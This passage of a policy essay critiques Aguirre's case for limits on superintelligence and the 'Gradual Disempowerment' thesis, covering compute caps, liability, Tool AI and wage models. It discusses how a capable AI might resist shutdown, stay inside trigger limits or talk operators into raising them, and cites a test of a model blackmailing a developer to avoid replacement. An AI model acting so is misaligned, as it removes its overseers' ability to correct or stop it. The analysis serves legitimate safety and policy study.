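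To illustrate the difference in speed between AI and people, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of everyone else in the company. (In *Keep the Future Human* the staff run a hundred times faster.) The staff live through 400 hours while the boss sleeps for eight, and they wait 50 hours for an answer that takes the boss one. In the retelling by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, the well-meaning staff invent procedures for working around the chief executive so that the company can run in real time, and they end up taking over without anyone rebelling. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, found the analogy "quite persuasive".

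Aguirre's argument about complexity uses Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from control theory. He paraphrases it as saying that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. In the law's simplest form, a system can produce *D* different disturbances, the controller has *R* different responses, and any two disturbances that meet the same response lead to different outcomes. The controller then cannot get the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 100 outcomes remain possible. A superintelligence could do a vast number of things and its overseers could make only a few responses, so Aguirre compares the overseers to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the fern would have no way of steering it.

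Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A capable system that pursues any goal therefore has a strategic reason to resist its overseers, and the more capable side will usually win a contest between them.

Aguirre thinks people would lose control even if the system were perfectly aligned. A military commander whose AI adviser is right again and again will end up clicking "yes, go ahead", with no independent way to judge the advice. Competition makes this worse, because a commander who stops to think may lose to one who doesn't.

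Aguirre concludes that such AI would absorb power from whoever built it, and that the first country to build superintelligence would not possess it for long. If he is right, neither the United States nor China would gain by winning the race, so each has a selfish reason to stop. This argument will persuade only leaders who are fairly sure he is right. A president who sees a one-in-five chance of keeping control, and expects a rival to try, might still go ahead.

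### What Aguirre argues and what he assumes

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". He explains in a note that he chose "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough and less well checked than those of pure mathematics, but the phrase still overstates them. He cites a book by Yampolskiy for these results. Yampolskiy's earlier paper, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), starts by observing that the possibility of control "has not been formally established", then offers arguments and evidence against it. The lack of a proof that people can control superintelligence doesn't make control impossible.

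People can control a system that acts faster than they do. A nuclear reactor can go wrong faster than its operators can react, so engineers fit it with automatic systems that insert the control rods when a reading passes a set limit. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically in much the same way. In both cases people set the limits in advance and a simple mechanism enforces them.

Ashby's law doesn't rule this out either. Its counting argument works only if the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. An off switch breaks that condition, because the machine ends up off whatever it was doing. The fern has too few responses to run the company, but one good response might be enough to prevent a disaster.

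The argument therefore depends mostly on strategic behavior. Unlike a reactor, a superintelligence with a reason to avoid shutdown might learn which limits trigger one and stay just inside them, or talk its operators into raising them. This assumes that the system's aims conflict with those of its overseers, which Aguirre partly argues for and partly takes for granted. He supports it with reasoning about goals and resources, and with evidence he gave Greenberg, including a test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail a developer to prevent its own replacement. Such tests show that some models can behave this way, but they don't establish that every sufficiently capable system will.

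Aguirre also assumes that the gap between overseer and system will be enormous. AI companies hope to keep the gap small by having each generation of AI help to align the next. Aguirre responds with another story about the fern, in which it charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes instructions for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but the company will serve the fern only as far as its managers and shareholders happen to care about children and ferns.

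The story shows how errors could accumulate along the chain, but it leaves out any checking between the grades. Researchers are still trying to find out how much checking is possible. Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones did not settle the question, because its success did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Greenberg suggested that smarter models might instead be easier to control, because they better understand what people want. Aguirre agreed that they would understand this better but saw less reason to expect them to care. He thought the models' ethics might be growing more coherent as they became more capable, which would help with alignment more than with control. *Control Inversion* also makes one exception, for formally verified systems that developers extend gradually and with extreme care. Its claim therefore covers superintelligence built roughly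 as companies build AI now, and is more defensible in that form than as a near-theorem about all possible machines.

### Counting, caps, liability and licences

*Keep the Future Human* proposes four practical measures. Aguirre told Greenberg that he would like to rely mainly on safety standards, backed by liability, and to use caps on computation as a "blunt instrument" to stop anyone still heading for superintelligence.

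**Compute accounting.** Aguirre proposes an unusually inclusive rule for counting the computation that governments would cap. For any output of an AI system, the developer traces back every computation that could have changed it, including training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If a larger model supplied some of the training data, that model's training counts too. The tracing stops wherever a person significantly changed the input. Developers would report their totals to a regulator for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second when running. The second figure was very roughly the capacity of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or of 100 newer B200s, which together cost about $5 million. Developers could at first submit quarterly estimates made in good faith, which cryptographic proof would later replace.

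Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind any output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By Aguirre's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about one-fiftieth of the first cap, and no model had reached that cap by March 2025.

The running cap is harder to interpret, because how fast it lets a system work depends on the kind of model. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed, and on that basis a system at the cap could work 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a person. But models that reason at length use far more. OpenAI's o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is the full amount the cap allows.

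A system running at the maximum rate would reach the total cap of 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Since the total includes running as well as training, an agent that builds on its own earlier work at full speed would reach the cap within that time. If a person significantly changed its instructions, the tracing would stop there and the earlier work would no longer count. The rule therefore encourages human involvement, although the meaning of "significant" would be open to dispute.

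In Aguirre's sketch, the US executive branch would begin by asking companies to stop any training run above the cap, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to follow. Within a year or so it would require large runs to be registered and AI chips to have security features. A big cluster would stop computing unless it regularly received permission from a remote "governor". Later the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could raise the caps if safety improved, or lower them as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation.

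Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Under ordinary US law, a victim generally has to show that a company was at fault. Aguirre would treat building or running such AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like handling explosives, so the developer would pay for any harm regardless of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies involved, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop.

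Under a safe harbour, a developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it stayed at a tenth of the caps or less, or that it came with strong guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre prefers this approach to detailed rules because companies can choose how to respond and legislators could pass it without first agreeing on technical standards.

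Liability is a weak deterrent in one respect that Dean Ball pointed out in the debate with Tegmark: a company cannot pay for harm larger than its assets. Personal penalties help a little, but they apply only to negligence or misconduct, so they won't deter directors who honestly believe their system is safe. After a loss of control, there might also be no court to sue in. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, so he also proposes a regulator.

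**Tiered licensing.** A new agency would apply the tiers in the table and approve safety cases, which independent auditors would check. At the upper tiers, developers would have to satisfy the agency before training as well as before release. The check before training matters because a company that has spent billions on a system will be under great pressure to use it.

### Tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI

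In an endorsement on the essay's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans* (Keep the Future Human), Stuart Russell reduces the essay to three points: creating AGI is suicidal, people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and they can get those benefits without it. The last point is the fifth premise of the argument for limits, and Aguirre supports it with what he calls Tool AI.

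Tool AI is AI that stays controllable by not combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. It includes narrow scientific systems, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and general assistants at about human level. Developers could also combine these types. They might use half of a computing budget to train a general model and the other half to make it superhuman in a few fields, or connect several models and ordinary software in a way that lets people follow what passes between them.

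Where a tool does act on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 this was possible only for short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to make it possible for longer programs and more complex properties. The Riemann proof suggests that he was right about AI's ability to prove things, though no one has yet defined "stays under human control" precisely enough to prove it.

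Aguirre expects a lot from such tools. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and solved a problem that biologists had failed to solve for decades. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without larger models. Beyond science and medicine, Aguirre lists assistants legally required to put their users' interests first, and systems that help hostile groups understand each other or summarise the views of a whole city's residents.

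Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer under his proposal and calls that "a real cost". But he argues that humanity can still get those benefits later, whereas it could not undo a catastrophe. People who die in the meantime would not benefit, so the harm from waiting depends heavily on how long the wait is.

But AlphaFold may not be typical, because protein folding has a clear measure of success, which makes it well suited to a narrow system. Aguirre himself told Greenberg that a program that wrote only poetry would probably need general language ability, and he notes that self-driving cars needed broad knowledge of the world. The Riemann proof also came from a general model, Claude. These examples don't refute the case for tools, but they suggest that people who want the largest benefits will have trouble giving up generality or intelligence, and would have to give up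 autonomy instead.

In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would construct theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without goals of its own or any means of acting in the world. Aguirre would accept a system that is weak in autonomy, generality or intelligence, so he is content with an autonomous car because it is narrow. Bengio wants to keep generality and intelligence, even at a superhuman level, and remove agency entirely. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

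Aguirre's caps would still apply to such a system, because they cover passive models too. Below the caps, its tier would depend on how easily someone could make it act. A user could ask which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, have an ordinary program carry it out, report the result and ask again. The combined system would then be an agent, even if the model inside it has no goals.

### Why tools become agents

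People will build that kind of loop because agents are more useful. A self-driving car is more useful than a route planner, for example, because the passenger can sleep on the way. A company that uses AI only for advice has to pay people to act on it, and may lose business to a competitor whose AI does both. Developers face this pressure even if they have good intentions.

Aguirre's own account of why early chatbots stayed tools strengthens the objection. He writes that this was partly by design, but largely because they weren't competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. In his example, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step task with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 99% per step the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. A developer who only wants a more accurate tool, and succeeds, therefore also removes much of what kept the tool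 from working as an agent, so in this respect intelligence and autonomy can't be adjusted independently.

In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre admits that pushing hard on any one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training "myopic" models with a deliberately weakened ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would be worse products, and a user could often get around the oracle's restriction by rephrasing the question.

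In his better reply, he told Greenberg that the market mostly pushes companies towards systems that are general, intelligent and autonomous at once, that only the cost of computing discourages this, and that governments would have to intervene. Strict liability is a sensible way to intervene, because it targets the economic advantage that creates the problem. A company would deploy an agent only where the extra value exceeded the extra legal risk. But this would have worked much better if the law had been in place before agents spread.

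### Where the agents of late 2026 fall

At the end of 2025, some technology commentators on X decided that AGI had arrived. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) traces the excitement to updates that let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complete complex tasks far more reliably and with far less supervision.

Aguirre sets more than one threshold, and whether such systems have crossed them depends on which one is used. They have not reached full AGI in his sense, which requires doing essentially everything that top experts do. The best agent fails on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

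The threshold for RT-3 is much lower. Agents that write most of Anthropic's code and run research experiments are strongly autonomous by Aguirre's definition, and the models behind them are plainly general. The only real doubt is whether they are intelligent enough, which for a general model means matching human experts across a broad range of tasks. A developer could cite the failed freelance projects, but a regulator could cite the many that the best agent completed at least as well as a professional, as well as its maker's part in the Riemann proof. The regulator seems to have the better case, so the leading agents probably belong in RT-3.

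The RT-4 line is harder to check from outside, because leading developers don't usually publish their training compute. Aguirre's counting rule would also give higher totals than the usual one. If AI wrote code for a training run or generated some of the data, the computation used to produce that code or data counts too, unless a person significantly changed it. A model that its developer counts as under 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore be over that limit under Aguirre's rule.

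If a government adopted the proposal in December 2026, strict liability could take effect first, since it needs no technical standards. Compute reports would come next and would show whether any model already exceeded the caps. RT-3 would be the difficult part, because each developer would have to give the authority a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, and none could. Developers would then have to withdraw the agents from the market or limit them in ways that users couldn't easily reverse. Limiting them would not be an option for models whose weights anyone can download, because Aguirre tells regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

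The government could instead exempt existing agents and set the limit just above them. This would be much easier politically, but it would weaken Aguirre's case that people can manage the tools they keep. He said they "probably" could, as long as the tools stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025.

In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released on 11 May 2026, Aguirre again argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the model and international cooperation. External guardrails make sense when agents are already in use, because they don't require the model itself to be passive. But if *Control Inversion* is right, they will hold only while the system is not much more capable than the people and tools guarding it.

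When Aguirre made his proposal in March 2025, companies had not yet finished building the systems he wanted to prevent. He warned that a system is extremely difficult to withdraw once people are using it. A government that applied his tiers now would have to withdraw several systems already in use.

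## The argument that replacing workers and decision-makers is itself a danger

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the future without a sudden takeover or any AI breaking a rule, as AI replaces them in work, government and culture. Suppose every agent that Aguirre's rules would take off the market were perfectly obedient. A company whose agents kept its accounts well and cheaply would still need fewer accountants, and the paper argues that enough choices like this could end human influence. This argument supports the fourth premise of the case for limits, which would remain even if alignment were solved.

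### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that large institutions serve human interests fairly well. They attribute this partly to people steering institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly to institutions needing people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every modern economy has had it.

A person in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has wages to spend. Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing conscripts has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs secret police, who can refuse orders. Culture depends on people too, since ideas spread from person to person. An ideology that ruins its believers eventually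 runs short of them, which limits how much harm it can do.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left the rest to people. A calculator still needed a person to decide what to calculate, but AI may be able to make that decision too. A company can then pay for computing instead of wages, and a government can collect its taxes from AI companies, have software draft its regulations and send drones to police protests. AI systems can also write, recommend and even consume songs and arguments, so a destructive ideology might keep spreading after its human believers had been ruined.

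This outcome could come about even if nobody wants it. Competition pushes firms to stop requiring human approval, just as it pushes them to turn AI tools into agents. Payroll taxes and employment law apply to human workers but mostly not to AI, which gives employers another reason to replace people with AI. Students who expect a profession to disappear stop training for it, and employers then have to rely on AI even sooner.

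Losses in one system also speed up losses in the others. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government responds by taxing those profits to pay everyone an income, people come to depend on officials instead of employers. Those officials need them less than before, because people no longer fund the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The same thing happens if people ask the government to protect them from AI propaganda, because officials then gain power over what people read.

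The paper describes two possible results. In the milder one, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but decide very little. In the harsher one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The milder result is a fairly plausible consequence of replacing workers and decision-makers with AI. The harsher one requires more assumptions, mainly that nobody with power will pay to keep other people alive.

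### Bargaining power, agency and permanence

*Gradual Disempowerment* combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

People could lose bargaining power, the ability to withhold something others need. Workers have it when they can strike, and soldiers have it when they can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI that is a good substitute for them is enough to remove this power. Obedient AI makes the loss worse, since a general with perfectly obedient drones need not worry about mutiny.

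They could also lose agency and skill by letting AI decide for them until they can no longer decide well themselves. People can forget some skills without becoming less free. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of navigating by the stars, for people who have satellite navigation. The loss matters when people need the skill to understand their situation, judge it by their own values and act accordingly. An AI adviser can cause such a loss just by being helpful and usually right, as in Aguirre's story of the commander who keeps clicking "yes".

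The last claim is that people could never recover what they had lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People could depend on AI without either loss. Still, an obedient AI workforce could make a bad government permanent by replacing the officials and soldiers who might otherwise abandon it.

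The case for limits rests mainly on the claim that the loss would be permanent. If people could reverse it, they could learn from the damage, as they did with car crashes. But this claim also has the least evidence, since no society has yet stopped needing its people.

### A treasury that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country produces $1,000 billion a year, of which workers receive $600 billion and owners of capital $400 billion. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. Then AI takes over most of the work. Output doubles, but wages fall to $200 billion, and the companies that own the AI receive most of the rest. Tax rates stay the same.

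| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax from capital | $80 billion | $360 billion |
| Total revenue | $260 billion | $420 billion |
| Workers' share of revenue | 69% | 14% |
| Extra tax if better schools raise wages by 10% | $18 billion | $6 billion |
| Extra tax if new power stations raise capital income by 5% | $4 billion | $18 billion |
| Tax lost in a month-long general strike | about $22 billion | $5 billion |

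(The last row assumes that machines stand idle without workers before the change and keep running after it.)

Suppose AI has replaced workers and the finance minister has more money than ever. Suppose also that the schools and the power stations would each cost $15 billion a year, and that the power stations now bring in enough tax revenue to cover their cost, as only the schools did before. A minister who bears nobody ill will and only wants to balance the budget then has a reason to cut the schools and build the power stations. A general strike would be a nuisance rather than the emergency it used to be, but if a few AI companies pay most of the capital tax, the minister has to take their threat to move abroad seriously.

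Real governments depend on wages somewhat less than this one does at the start. In the rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply about a quarter of tax revenue, according to *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as capital's share of income approaches one, the most a government can raise by taxing labour falls towards zero as a share of output, because even a 100% tax cannot collect more than workers earn. They suggest moving to consumption taxes. If AI systems themselves later absorb a growing share of resources, the government could tax AGI capital directly. In their simplest model, the tax rate equals people's discount rate, commonly about 4%.

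This addresses the worry that governments will run out of money, but does little for citizens' bargaining power. If most people live on transfers, a tax on their spending mostly returns the government's own money, and a tax on AGI capital does not involve them. Korinek and Lockwood also ask what a government should do if it wants the best for its citizens, whereas Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would keep wanting this.

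The closest real examples are "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of the milder danger, where governments provide for citizens quite generously but give them little say.

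Norway is the usual counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and is thoroughly democratic, but it was already a democracy with a working tax system when it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive a change in who funds them if they are already in place. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its people to work.

### What models of full automation predict for wages

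*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a very large number of small tasks, ordered by how much computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below some threshold, and the threshold rises over time. (The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task humans can, a stricter definition than usual.) The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does not easily make up for doing less of another. While machines cannot do some tasks, people are the bottleneck, and extra machines make their work more valuable. But as the threshold rises, workers have to crowd into the remaining tasks.

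Call the share of tasks that machines can do Φ, the stock of capital *K* and the supply of labour *L*. Labour stays scarce while

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with *K*/*L* at 4.6. If it stayed there, labour would stop being scarce when Φ reached 4.6/5.6, or about 82%, with nearly a fifth of tasks still beyond any machine. Workers would then compete with machines for the marginal task, and the wage would fall to what a unit of capital earns. With their parameters, that means a fall from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. Saving can delay the fall, because new capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. The simulations cover four versions of this race:

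| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
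| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

These are illustrations, and the result depends heavily on whether the complexity of the tasks people can do has an upper limit, which nobody knows.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. In this model, AGI can do any work with enough compute, and a worker earns the value of the compute needed to replace them. In the simplest case, output equals *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's computing capacity, *H* is the compute needed to replace all human work, and *A* is the value of a unit of compute. Labour's share of income is then *H*/(*Q* + *H*). Labour gets half when *Q* equals *H* and 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*, although each worker earns the same in both cases. Restrepo, who is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council,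 concludes that average wages would end up higher than before AGI while labour's share fell towards zero.

The two models predict different wages mainly because they assume different amounts of machinery are needed to replace a worker. They predict the same workers' share of output once automation is complete, and that share matters more for gradual disempowerment. If workers produce 1% of output, the economy would lose very little if they all stopped working, however well each of them had been paid.

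Other models predict better outcomes for workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive as the tasks reserved for people dwindle, if technology makes the remaining workers productive enough or capital grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as labour's share of income fell. Some workers can still lose when the average rises, however. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay falls in absolute terms for workers whom AI can replace and rises faster than GDP for workers who complement it.

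None of these models can show that full automation will happen, or when. They are also of little use for studying power, because they cover who earns what but not whether a government would still answer to people it no longer needed.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total earned in the economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. This doesn't necessarily mean that Americans are earning less, according to the article, because profits have grown faster than pay.

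The fall in labour's share began long before generative AI, so the figure does not by itself show the mechanism at work. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a different measure, labour's share of income in businesses outside farming. It stood at 66.2% at the end of 1960, was mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010, and reached 53.7% in early 2026. It fell to 52.8% the next quarter, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but a national total cannot separate its effect from those of trade,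 weaker unions or companies with more power to raise prices.

ITIF (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the long series. It argues that labour's share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, despite enormous technological change, and that displaced workers often found new occupations, including ones the new technology created. The latest official figure is well below that range, although the two measures may not match exactly. Kulveit and colleagues also call labour's share remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century, but they use this to show how much the economy has depended on people. Their answer to ITIF is that earlier machines competed for the old jobs but not for the new ones. The historical record cannot settle this because it includes no machine that could compete for both.

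Labour's share is also a poor measure of political influence. It fell by more than twelve percentage points between 1960 and 2026, while voting rights in the United States expanded.

### People who hand their judgement to AI

The evidence on agency is more direct. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains as accepting an AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. Their experiments used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could choose whether to ask ChatGPT, and more than half did.

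In an experiment with 359 people, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on answers, given to half of the participants, would make people more careful. PsyPost reports that the combination raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Because the same people received both, the experiment does not show which of them helped.

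These were short puzzles with almost nothing at stake, and trusting a source that is usually right can be sensible. The experiments also didn't follow anyone long enough to find out whether their reasoning got worse. But they do show that many people fail to notice when the advice is bad, and that an incentive reduces the problem without removing it.

Sharma and colleagues had AI models rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, on their potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users later said they regretted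 sending messages the AI had written for them.

The study measured mostly potential harm, and it looked at single conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone became less capable over months of use. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is not very strict on a scale with only four levels. Most of its lead authors' evidence also concerns individuals, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions. (Two people worked on both papers.)

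In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trains its assistant to please people may therefore end up with one that encourages them to defer to it, even if the assistant does exactly what it was trained to do and nobody at the company intended the effect.

### Owning capital, voting and comparative advantage

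The most detailed critique, a set of rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages would disappear but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems would own nothing unless people let them, and even if they earned wages, governments could tax those at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds. On this view, humanity as a whole would keep its wealth, and with it most of its influence over what companies make and what culture survives.

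But most people own very little capital. The critique accepts this and predicts that power will concentrate among a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials. For everyone else, losing influence to a few dozen people with obedient machines may be little better than losing it to the machines. Such concentrated power resembles the tyranny that Dean Ball told Tegmark he feared most. Spreading ownership in advance would help, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest public investment funds that hold shares in AI companies. But a share is a legal claim that has value only while a government is willing to enforce it.

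People could also use their votes, which do not depend on having a job. Retired people cannot strike and many pay little income tax, yet politicians court them, so a group can have influence without supplying labour. But retired people live among workers, officials and soldiers whom the government needs and who expect it to respect elections. Nobody knows whether a government that needed none of these people would still respect elections.

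Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. By this logic, people should always have something useful to do, however good AI becomes. Restrepo agrees that they could still earn a wage, but shows why the principle does not keep essential work in human hands. If people alone supplied energy while AI did everything else, the limited number of people would soon lead to an energy shortage that held back the whole economy, and automating energy would become profitable too. Comparative advantage can therefore leave people with an income but no leverage, because they would be doing work that the economy can grow without. Restrepo's examples of such work include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

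Even the income may be small. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if there are always some tasks that machines can't do.

### Whether aligned AI could warn and represent people

If researchers solve alignment, everyone could have a truthful and very capable AI adviser. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions how the leaders of the United States, China and the big AI companies would then lose power, since their advisers would warn them and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critique guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

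This argument is a good one about leaders but is weaker for everybody else, because an honest adviser can tell a redundant worker that workers are losing their leverage but cannot restore it. The critique also depends on a particular meaning of "aligned". An assistant that flatters a user who wants flattery may well be aligned in the usual sense, but the critique requires AI that looks after people's long-term interests and tells them things they would rather not hear. Users in the study by Sharma and colleagues tended to approve of the opposite behaviour.

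Another objection in the critique is that handing decisions to AI might not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a wise, well-meaning AI might govern better. That depends partly on whether people value self-government only for its results. But even someone who cares only about results should want to be able to take the decisions back, in case the AI turns out to be less wise than it seemed.

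Another objection is that a gradual process leaves time to respond. People could watch the problem develop, learn far more about it, and use AI to help solve it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, and that if progress stalled while employers still needed many people, disempowerment would stall too. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can still intervene now, but they worry that the process weakens the means of intervening, such as strikes, elections and officials who refuse orders. They have not shown at what point it would be too late, and they list finding such thresholds as a research question. Until someone finds one, the fear of irreversibility is reasonable and has a plausible mechanism behind it, but irreversibility is not established.

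### A limit on intelligence or on replacement

An employer could replace an accountant with an AI system that is no better than an ordinary accountant but costs a tenth as much. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario requires no sudden jump in ability. A country could therefore fully enforce the 2025 statement's prohibition on superintelligence and still go through the whole scenario with AI at about human level.

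A lower ceiling on AI would help workers more. If a limit permanently kept 10% of tasks beyond the reach of machines in Korinek and Suh's model, their parameters imply that wages would be nearly ten times their starting level once capital had caught up, because everything else would depend on tasks that only people could do. Under full automation, wages would be little more than a third of their starting level. The contrast assumes that tasks cannot easily replace one another, and a real limit would apply to compute or test scores, which do not correspond neatly to jobs. Still, it suggests that in the long run workers have most to gain from AI that cannot do every task. Aguirre's Tool AI is meant to be limited in this way.

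Governments could also restrict replacement directly. Kulveit and colleagues mention rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue that subsidise human work, and bans on AI owning assets. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society keeps for people even when machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. They also find that slower automation could benefit workers considerably, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output, and progress in areas such as medicine would slow.

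Rules of this kind address the actual danger, but they would be harder to enforce than a limit on frontier training. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, while every business and ministry could gain by quietly letting AI make a decision that the law reserves for a person. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the more people gain by evading it. A country that kept people in charge might also fall behind one that did not.

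The argument therefore supports limits on replacement more directly than it supports a ban on superintelligence. It still gives one reason for the ban, because superintelligence would make lost influence much harder to recover if people could no longer outthink whatever had replaced them. It also raises a problem with the ban's conditions. Scientists might agree that a superintelligence was safe and controllable if its owners could control it perfectly, even though everyone else had lost their leverage. Only the second condition, strong public buy-in, could prevent that, and only if the public decides while governments still need the public's cooperation.

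## Whether the safety record of 2026 meets the condition

The 2025 statement would lift its prohibition only after scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably. Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody can test it yet, and the nearest evidence comes from the models of 2026. These are far weaker, so it should be much easier to show that they are safe.

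### What a safety case has to show

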